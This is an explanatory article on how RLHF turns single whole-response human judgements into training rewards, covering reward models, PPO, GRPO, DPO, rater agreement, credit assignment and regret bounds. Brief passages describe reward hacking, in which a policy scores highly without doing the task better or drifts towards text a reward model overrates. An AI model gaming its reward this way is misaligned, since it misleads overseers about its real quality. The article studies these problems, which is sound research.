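# Whole-Response Scoring in RLHF and Why Accurate Overall Ratings Are Hard to Obtain

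## How human judgements become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for many tasks, such as summarising a text well or replying tactfully. RLHF replaces the written rule with a model of what human judges prefer. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games before language models, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the company had trained this way.

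RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of training that follow the initial training on internet text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning, for which RLHF is the main method, adjusts style and other qualities that people recognise but cannot easily quantify. The newest kind rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a mathematics problem.

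In preference fine-tuning, a person usually gives a single verdict, either on one complete response or on a comparison of two. Training then treats that verdict as information about everything in the response. How much an inaccurate verdict matters, and whether verdicts on smaller parts would work better, depends on how training uses it.

### From prompt to trained policy

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it is a rule for choosing the next action. A chatbot's actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of actions, such as a robot's whole run or a chatbot's whole response. A *segment* is a contiguous part of a trajectory, such as a sentence, a reasoning step or a two-second clip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) writes a trajectory as (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁,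 …), where each s is a state and each a is the action the policy chose in that state. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern that most later pipelines follow. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and fine-tuned it on answers that hired raters had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model then answered each new prompt several times, and its responses differed because a language model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes. Raters from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

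The team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts a score for any new response. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into word predictions, and had the network output one number instead. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the internal summary of a prompt and its response consists of 4,096 numbers, which a reward model reduces to a single score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

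In the last stage the policy answered about 31,000 prompts with no rater involved. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in this case; GRPO is a later alternative) made high-scoring responses more probable. Training aimed to maximise the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π₀ the policy before this stage, and β a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as π gives its response a higher probability than π₀ did. Without it, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion.

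Some later methods, notably direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The human input can stay the same.

### Two answers, and two ways to judge them

Suppose a user asks a question in several parts. Answer A covers the whole question in ten sentences, one of which is false. Answer B covers half of the question in four sentences, all of them true.

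A rater can give each answer an *absolute rating*, a score on a scale, or make a *pairwise comparison* and choose the better of two answers. On a typical five-point scale from Lambert, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an absolute rating has no built-in reference point, so the rater has to apply the same standard to every item. Different raters may also give the same answer different scores. In a comparison, each answer serves as the reference for the other, and being harsh on everything doesn't change which one the rater prefers. Comparing answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one, which is one reason pipelines moved beyond demonstrations.

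A comparison shows which answer the rater preferred, but not how much better it is or whether it is good, since both answers may be wrong. In some interfaces, raters are also asked how strong their preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, early projects that used an eight-point scale of this kind still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

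### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison yields a winner, while reinforcement learning needs a number. Most pipelines connect the two with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

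Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Either way, training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, but it moves them further if the rater chose B, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

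Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a single score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The formula also applies to control tasks, where the score of a trajectory or clip is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for its steps.

The formula also determines how training treats disagreement. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is again about 1. Bradley–Terry assigns the same scores whether all 100 raters found the choice close, or all were certain but 73 cared mostly about coverage and 27 mostly about truth.

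### Two ways a judgement can be coarse

A verdict on A and B is coarse in length, because it covers ten sentences or four at once. It is also coarse in content, because it merges every *criterion*, or quality that a rater could judge separately, such as correctness or coverage. These two kinds of coarseness are easy to confuse, but a pipeline can refine either one without changing the other. Kaufmann and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They use "granularity" for whether feedback covers a whole episode, a segment or a single step, and "abstraction" for whether it judges raw behaviour or particular features of it.

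Liu and colleagues reproduce a real comparison that shows the effect of merging several judgements into one label. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The second answer won, but the label does not record whether it won for the name, the caution or the fuller sentence, and each reason would imply a different change to the policy.

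The table places common kinds of feedback on the two axes, with a question that a rater might answer about A or B.

| | All criteria merged | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole response** | Ranking, overall score, thumbs up or down. *Is A better than B?* | Yes/no questions about the complete response. *Does A contain anything false?* |
| **Segment** | Comparison of two clips; good/average/bad rating of one clip. *Is this sentence of A a good one?* | Correctness label on each reasoning step; comparison of two clips on speed alone. *Is this sentence of A true?* |

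Whole-response ratings usually fall in the top left cell, and a judgement in any of the other three is a *finer judgement*. The raters for InstructGPT made judgements of both kinds in the top row. They ranked responses, gave them overall scores from 1 to 7, and answered eleven yes/no questions about them, such as whether a response contained made-up information or broke a constraint in the instruction. The reward model was trained only on the rankings.

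For the bottom row, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that collects several kinds of feedback on control tasks such as simulated walking and driving. Raters can compare two segments overall, or rate one segment as good, average or bad. In attribute feedback, they compare the two segments separately on each criterion, such as speed, stride length and posture. The counterpart for language models is the process reward model, which learns from a label of correct, neutral or incorrect on every step of a chain of reasoning. The platform's keypoint feedback fits the grid badly, because it is fine-grained in time but raters only mark the important moments, such as picking up a key, without grading them.

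Some criteria cannot be judged by splitting a response into parts and rating each one separately. Each sentence of B is sound and complete, and a rater can see what is missing only by considering all four together against the question.

### Agreement and accuracy

No answer key exists for "is A better than B", so researchers mostly check a rater's verdict against the verdicts of other raters. Percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, is the simplest measure of *inter-rater agreement*. It flatters the raters, because two people who decided every comparison by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out, the formula is

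κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. If two raters agree on 84% of comparisons and each chooses the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.68. If they instead sort 100 responses into acceptable and unacceptable, and each accepts 90, chance agreement rises to 82% and the same 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11. Kappa is this low because the raters hardly agree on which responses are unacceptable. Each rejects ten, and they have only two of those in common.

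Kappa can also be low because raters divide up the material differently. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) discusses labels for classroom videos on which raw agreement often exceeded 90% while kappa stayed low. The original researchers attributed this to small differences in when each rater marked an event as starting, even though the raters agreed about what had happened. The same problem can arise whenever raters judge segments without fixed boundaries.

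On a numerical scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, while weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give partial credit for near misses. The average gap between raters sometimes gives a very different impression of agreement. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored AI-written justifications for fact-checks from 0 to 10. For coherence, the average gap between their scores was 0.46 points, averaged over three models, and 92% of the pairs were within one point. Yet alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance. The paper attributes this to a narrow range of scores. When nearly every item gets about the same score, small gaps between raters are as large as the differences between items. Such ratings are poor training data for a reward model despite the small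 gaps, because the model learns from differences between responses and the two raters agreed on almost none of them.

All of these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Thomas and colleagues give the example of observers who measure students' engagement by counting raised hands. They will agree closely but all miss the student who is following in silence. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret because, as James notes, the item itself may be ambiguous.

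Suppose ten raters read A and B without checking any facts, and all ten prefer A without noticing its false sentence. Ten more raters of the same kind would not help, because averaging cancels noise, the random scatter in people's judgements, but preserves bias, the error they share. The reward model then learns to score answers like A highly, despite the false sentence. The accuracy figures that developers publish for reward models don't show whether the ratings are right, because they measure how often the model predicts raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, report 69.6% accuracy for raters whose judgements were not used in training.

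Raters can often check a single criterion against an outside source. They can use a reference work to confirm that a sentence is false, and reread the question to see what B left out. An overall verdict also requires deciding how much one false sentence should count against leaving half of the question unanswered, and that decision can change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful rater could have correctly ranked A above B under the first instruction and B above A under the second.

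## Why most pipelines ask for one judgement of the whole response

At different times, researchers have asked people to judge single actions, clips of a second or two, whole runs and finished texts, and they chose each mostly for practical reasons.

### From single actions to short clips

Some early systems took feedback on individual actions. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the program and rewards or punishes its decisions as they happen. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that the reward people give for an action can depend on what the learner usually does. A trainer may praise a slightly better move at first but stop once it becomes routine, even though the move is still as good. Kaufmann and colleagues add that rewarding every action takes a lot of human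 effort, and that training slows down while the program waits for the person.

Preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, asked people for preferences, which are easier to give. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the program shows an expert one complete run, and the expert ranks it against the best run so far. The program then updates its model of the expert's preferences and chooses the next run to show. The motivating case was swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get. About two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and treating cancer in a simulation.

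In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach much harder tasks, which needed hundreds or thousands of judgements. They had raters judge clips of only one to two seconds. A rater saw two clips and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the program did in training. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

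Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about a hundred times more comparisons than Akrour's group had, in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison of clips took less than a tenth as long as a comparison of whole runs. The two projects also differed in their tasks, reward models and learning algorithms, so these figures don't show that a minute spent on clips teaches more than a minute spent on whole runs.

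"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested clips against single frames, on the robotics tasks only. A program supplied 700 labels per run by always choosing the option with the higher true reward, and the results were averaged over five runs. Single frames did much worse, and matching the clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Since a program gave the labels, human confusion can't explain the gap. A label on a clip carries information about the summed reward of many moments rather than just one.

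A second reason to avoid very short clips was that human raters needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening an already short clip saved little time. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, and the team tried to pick the shortest length at which this was true. Even that length may have been too short for the Atari game Qbert, where the program never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

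Control research still uses both trajectories and segments as units of comparison. In *CRED* (2026), a robotics paper, people choose between two trajectories. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses pairs of segments, but replaces the human rater with an AI model that can interpret images.

### The return to complete outputs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text and made the complete output the unit of judgement again. Raters read a prompt and picked the best of four outputs. The reward model gave each complete output a single score, whereas Christiano's had added up predicted rewards for every time step.

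Some of these complete outputs were very short. In the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book by 24 tokens, roughly a sentence, which a rater could take in about as fast as a video clip. In later projects, people still judged complete outputs, but the outputs were longer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), evaluators compared pairs of complete summaries of Reddit posts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest reply and continued from there.

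In chat, the "whole response" is one turn in a conversation, so a conversation with ten model turns gets ten judgements, none of which covers the whole conversation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers have to choose between efficient, high-quality feedback and feedback on long conversations. The researchers expect RLHF to work less well on long conversations whichever developers choose.

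### Do the reasons hold up?

Saving rater time is an obvious reason to ask for one verdict, but raters spend their time differently on text than on video. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-word article with 100-word summaries. Judging one summary means reading 1,100 words, while judging four means reading 1,400, or 350 per summary, which is why Ziegler and colleagues offered four options. Shorter clips saved time in video labelling, but halving a single summary would save only 50 of the 1,100 words because most of the reading is in the prompt.

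Once raters have read the whole response, however, they could judge each sentence without reading anything more. The effort of reading therefore explains why raters should see the complete response, but not why they should give only one verdict. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a compromise from control research in which raters judge individual steps but see several steps from the same episode together for context. They also warn that fine-grained feedback is often tedious to give.

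Smaller units of text are also harder to compare. Two answers to the same question are easy to compare, but the third sentence of one has no counterpart in the other. Christiano's clips usually started from different situations too, and the method still worked. With sentences, though, an absolute label such as "true" or "false" is often more natural than a comparison, and the rater then has no second item to use as a reference point.

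Some qualities, such as the coverage that answer B lacks, exist only in the whole response. Coherence depends on how sentences fit together. Tone also depends on the whole, since an apology that is polite once becomes irritating when repeated in every sentence. Similarly, in control tasks, no single frame contains a backflip. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people find trajectories less demanding to judge than separate actions because they can see the outcome.

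This is a good reason to judge complete responses, but it doesn't justify combining all the criteria into one rating. A rater can read all of B and answer only whether it covers the question. The reason also doesn't apply to every fault. The false sentence in A is in a specific place, and an overall rating doesn't record where.

People cannot rate single tokens, because a token such as "not" may be right or wrong depending on the words that follow it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) describes infrequent rewards as inherent to text, since people are unlikely to give feedback on incomplete sentences. A person can still read and assess individual sentences and reasoning steps.

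Rewarding individual reasoning steps also has problems. DeepSeek tried it early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, and gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's published reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score steps can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds ways to score highly without doing the task better. This is one laboratory's account, so it doesn't show that step rewards fail in general.

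Another argument is that users care about the outcome, such as a correct answer or a working program, and may not mind how the model got there. Outcomes are also easier to check than the steps that led to them. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to criticise each step of its own reasoning, but because there are no correct critiques to train on, it bases the reward for criticism on whether the model's verdict on its final answer was right. The argument is much weaker when the rater can't see the outcome. Someone rating tax advice, for example, can't see the eventual tax bill, so they have to judge the outcome by checking the claims in the text.

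Chatbot users also give unpaid feedback, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Because the button normally applies to the whole reply, the feedback does too. Casper and colleagues expect cost pressure to push companies towards this free data, and warn that it may be biased or deliberately poisoned. The user has also normally seen only one reply, so the click doesn't provide the comparison needed to train a Bradley–Terry model.

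Whole-response labels also fit existing training methods. A standard text reward model scores complete responses, and direct preference optimization compares how probable the policy makes a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Pairs of complete responses are the natural input for both. But the Bradley–Terry formula worked on Christiano's clips too, so it doesn't require complete trajectories. The fit exists partly because developers built today's tools around whole-response labels.

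These reasons make a good case for having a rater read the complete response and judge some things about it as a whole, but a much weaker one for collecting nothing else. The main advantages of a single judgement are that it is quick to give and simple to use.

### Richness against efficiency

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much information a type of feedback conveys and how efficiently people can give it. They call this trade-off fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would remove it entirely.

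A comparison of whole responses conveys little information. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and a choice of the best of four carries at most two. Four responses can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a full ranking carries at most about 4.6 bits. True-or-false labels on the ten sentences of answer A could carry up to ten bits. All of these amounts are lower when the labels are careless or mistaken.

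Because comparisons leave out strength of preference, they can also train a model towards the worse behaviour. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of behaviour. Raters always value the first kind at 1. They value the second at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the other 60% and value it at 0. The second has the higher average value, at 4, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours the first.

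Each richer alternative has its own cost:

- Numerical scores express strength of preference, but take more mental effort than comparisons, and the order in which raters see the examples affects the scores.
- Labels from a fixed list are quick to give. They mislead if the right label is not on the list.
- Corrections, where the person improves the output, take a lot of effort and depend on the person's skill.
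- Written comments convey the most per judgement, but turning them into a reward is difficult because people write imprecisely.

Casper's trade-off concerns the form of the feedback, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar one for the length of the behaviour being judged. Judging a long stretch gives people context and covers more behaviour, but doesn't show which part deserved the judgement. Feedback on short stretches is much easier to learn from but often impractical to collect. Both the form and the length of a whole-response comparison make it easier to collect.

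### What recent pipelines score

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward in current training: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and *rubrics*, which are lists of separately checked criteria. In all three, the reward goes to a generated response.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, was trained with rewards from rules that checked the answer and its format. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model because it was concerned about reward hacking. It trained the model with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and assigns a reward to each (*ArrowGEV*, 2026).

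*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical reading notes, describes how Moonshot AI combined two systems for judging Kimi K2's responses. One marked answers to mathematics, coding and logic puzzles as pass or fail. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model judged its own responses by comparing them in pairs, guided by rubrics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human evaluators had made the pairwise comparisons.

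*GLM-5* (2026) describes a more varied pipeline from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. For reasoning tasks, specialised judge models and evaluation systems gave each response a binary outcome reward. For general tasks, the developers divided quality into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. They scored these using fixed rules, *outcome reward models* (which give a finished response a number) and *generative reward models* (language models that write out an evaluation). For agent tasks, such as fixing faults in real software, one reward covered the full record of the agent's work on a problem.

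According to its model card, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 (2026) by training specialist models with example answers and then GRPO, before merging them into one model. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that a generative reward model replaced the usual scalar one on tasks that are hard to verify. This reduced the need for human annotation, though the generative reward model still needed evaluation data built around rubrics. It is unclear how much human rating remains, since NVIDIA's page on the model lists the labelling method as "Undisclosed".

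| Model | What training scores | How often the score arrives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verified answer and format | Once per response |
| Kimi K2 | Verified answer; the model's own preference, guided by rubrics | Once per response |
| GLM-5 | Binary outcome; rules and reward models for general quality; result of an agent's run | Once per response or run, until a final stage with a signal for each token |
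| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubric-guided judgement by a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify | Once per response under standard GRPO, before the specialists are merged |

Rubrics change what the judge looks at, but the policy usually still receives one score per response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge checks each criterion separately, and a weighted formula combines the results into one number between 0 and 1 for ordinary GRPO training. In one of the methods tested in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the judge model instead reads a prewritten rubric and returns a single holistic score. Rubrics can substitute for a correct answer where none exists, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, finds that they also strengthen training on tasks with verifiable answers.

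The claim that most pipelines score the whole response is therefore accurate for these four models. It describes them less accurately if it means that a person gives an overall verdict, because programs and AI judges now do much of the scoring, and some of the judges consider several criteria separately. All four come from Chinese laboratories that release their models' weights, so they are weak evidence about the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

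The last stage of GLM-5's training is a real exception to one score per response. Zhipu AI had trained the model in several stages, and later stages could erode skills from earlier ones. To recover them, the developers used *on-policy distillation*: the model writes a response, and an earlier version of it, the teacher, supplies a signal for every token. The signal is

log[ π_teacher(token) / π(token) ]

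where each π is the probability that a model gave to that token in its context. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the current model gave it 0.1, the signal is about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. With the probabilities reversed the signal is −1.39. DeepSeek also used on-policy distillation to merge the specialists behind V4. The signal is as fine as it can be, but it measures agreement with another model, and no rater has judged the individual tokens. In GLM-5's case, several of the teachers had themselves learned from one score per response.

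## How one score trains every token, and what it costs the learner

Reinforcement learning changes a language model by making individual tokens more or less probable, but the reward model gives only one score to the whole response. The training algorithm therefore needs a way to attribute the score to individual tokens, a problem called *credit assignment*. The common algorithms do this crudely, and theorists have worked out how much extra data a learner needs when it receives only one score per run.

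### The score arrives at the last token

Training treats each token as an action and assigns the reward model's score to the last one, a special token that marks the end of the response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, the reward model scores only entire summaries, and the episode ends when the policy produces the end token. The discount factor is 1, so a final score of 1.5 counts as 1.5 for the first token too. A lower factor would make the score count for less at earlier tokens.

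A reward model outputs a number at every token, but developers can't use these numbers as a running score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that only the number at the end token is a valid score, because training never fits the others. In the models the paper examined, the numbers at earlier tokens were almost always negative.

Earlier tokens do get a reward, but it concerns drift rather than quality. The penalty for moving away from the starting model splits exactly into one term per token, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. As *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out, the reward for token t in PPO is

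r_t = −β · log[ π(token t) / π₀(token t) ], plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the starting model gave it 0.1. With β = 0.05, a value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. A token that has become less probable gets a small bonus instead. On average the terms add up to a penalty, so longer responses tend to be penalized more. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could stop a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning.

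*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that one can also describe RLHF at the level of completions, where the whole response is a single action with a single reward. Dividing credit remains a problem in practice, even though a single action seems to leave nothing to divide, because the update still has to change the probabilities of tokens.

### PPO estimates the value of unfinished text

PPO trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. It usually has the same architecture as the reward model and starts from the same weights. Its predictions allow training to judge a token by how the forecast changes. If the predicted reward drops after a token, the token probably did harm. With a discount factor of 1, the change is

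δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

where V_t is the prediction just before token t and V_(t+1) the prediction just after it. A token's *advantage* determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down. PPO computes the advantage by adding later changes to the immediate one, with shrinking weights:

advantage_t = δ_t + λ·δ_(t+1) + λ²·δ_(t+2) + …

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* set λ to 0.95, a common choice. A change 14 tokens later then counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a change 100 tokens later counts about 0.6% as much.

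Suppose answer A, with its one false sentence, ends with a score of 1.5. The value model predicts 1.2 just before the token that makes the sentence false and 0.7 just after it. The prediction then climbs by 0.008 per token and reaches 1.5 a hundred tokens later. Ignoring the drift penalty, the token's advantage is −0.5 from the drop plus about 0.15 from the discounted recovery, or about −0.35. PPO therefore makes the false token less probable, even though the answer scored well overall. With λ = 1, the recovery would count in full and the advantage would be +0.3.

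This only works if the value model's forecast drops when a false claim appears. The value model learns from the reward model's final scores, so it can learn to lower its forecast only if responses with false claims tend to score lower. If raters overlooked such claims, the forecast stays level and the false token gets credit along with the rest of the response.

Value models also predict poorly near the beginning of a long response. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites experiments in which they converged to nearly the same prediction for every early step. When the prediction hardly changes between steps, δ is close to zero. And with λ at 0.95, almost none of the gap between the final score and the prediction reaches tokens several hundred places earlier, so early tokens get very little useful credit.

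### GRPO gives every token the same advantage

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It compares each response's score with those of the other responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the response gets this same number. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that GRPO adds the drift penalty to the loss instead of the reward, so the penalty no longer makes the advantage vary from token to token.

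Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation under the version of the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If answer A is the first response, every token in its ten sentences gets +1, including those in the false sentence. Every token in the second response gets −1, including those in any true, useful sentence. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO separates better responses from worse ones but assigns no credit within a response.

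The same thing happens when a model uses tools. *TACO* (2026) points out that training reinforces a useless tool call whenever the run ends with a correct answer, and penalises a correct call whenever a later one makes the answer wrong. *DRACO* (2026) makes the same criticism of long agent runs, in which one number multiplies the update for every decision.

Training still works because many of these errors cancel. Suppose a habit of inventing dates appears in 1,000 responses, of which 450 win and 550 lose. With advantages of +1 and −1, the net push is −100, so the habit fades even though 450 pushes went the wrong way. A neutral habit, such as opening with "Sure", wins about as often as it loses, so its pushes roughly cancel. These pushes still add noise, and *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* notes that using a single advantage for all tokens can increase the variance of the updates.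 More data reduces the noise but doesn't correct a bias that raters share. If raters like the confident tone of the invented dates, the habit might win 550 times and lose 450, and training would strengthen it.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to unusual results. If one response in 16 scores 1 and the others score 0, the winner's advantage is about +3.9 and each loser's is about −0.26. If the judge gave that 1 by mistake, training reinforces every token of the response almost four times as strongly as it would for a winner in the evenly split group. If all the responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

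Direct preference optimization also treats each response as a unit. It computes β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] for both the chosen and the rejected response and puts the difference through the Bradley–Terry formula. Because each logarithm is a sum over tokens, the loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, all with the same strength. If both responses begin with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel. After the responses diverge, the tokens in A's false sentence get the same push as those in its true ones.

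Developers can assign credit to segments or single tokens instead of giving every token in a response the same credit. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several methods for this.

### Learning step rewards from totals

PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization are particular ways of using a score. Theorists ask how much any algorithm could learn from one. They often measure this by *regret*, the total reward a learner misses over K runs by not following the best policy from the start. If regret grows as √K, the average reward missed per run halves each time the number of runs quadruples.

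Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that knows which actions it took in which states, but receives only the sum of the rewards at the end. One total isn't enough to work out the individual rewards, but totals from different runs form a system of equations. Suppose one run takes action X three times and action Y once, and earns 1.4. Another takes X once and Y three times, and earns 2.6. Only a reward of 0.2 for X and 0.8 for Y fits both runs. Real totals are noisy, so Efroni and colleagues used least squares to find the step rewards that best fit all the totals.

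They proved that regret over K runs grows as √K with this kind of feedback. If the learner already knows how the environment works, their best bound is about S·A·H·√K, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per run. The algorithm that achieves this bound is too slow for large problems. A faster one has a bound of about (S·A)^(3/2)·H·√K.

The learner can work out separate rewards for X and Y from the totals only if the mix of the two actions varies between runs. If every run included each action twice, any two rewards with the right sum would fit. The method also relies on returning to the same states, but a language model's state is the whole text so far, which rarely recurs. A learner that works with text must therefore generalise from one text to another, and in RLHF the reward model does this.

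Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduced the feedback to one label per run, good or bad. A robot that folds clothes, for instance, would learn only whether the finished pile was right. They assumed that

P(good) = sigmoid(w · φ(τ))

where φ(τ) is a list of known features of the whole trajectory and w is a list of unknown weights. A feature doesn't have to be a sum over steps, so coverage of the question could be one. The best action may then depend on the whole history of the run as well as the current state, which makes planning harder. Chatterji and colleagues proved that regret still grows as the square root of the number of runs, but their bound also contains the square root of κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid. Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, κ is enormous.

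### Thumbs-up labels and shorter segments

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked how much it helps to label parts of a run. They divided a run of H steps into m segments of equal length and gave the learner one piece of feedback at the end of each. Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max. With *sum feedback*, the learner receives the segment's total reward plus some noise. With *binary feedback*, it receives a thumbs-up with probability sigmoid(segment total) and a thumbs-down otherwise.

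For binary feedback, the bound on their algorithm's regret contains the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m)

They also proved that, given enough runs, every algorithm's regret must include almost the same exponential factor on some problems. Because the exponent is divided by m, the number of segments, splitting a run into more segments can greatly reduce regret.

The factor comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which is 1 / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ + 2) at a total of x. The slope is about 0.00005 at x = 10 and 0.105 at x = 2. Where the slope is small, even a serious mistake barely changes the label. Suppose a run has 20 steps worth at most 0.5 each, so a perfect run totals 10. Suppose also that one bad action changes a step's score from +0.5 to −0.5. The table shows how this mistake changes the chance of a thumbs-up for the segment that contains it.

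| Segments (m) | Best possible segment total | Sigmoid slope there | Thumbs-up chance without and with the mistake | exp(H·r_max/2m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 | 99.995% → 99.988% | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.007 | 99.3% → 98.2% | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.105 | 88.1% → 73.1% | 2.7 |
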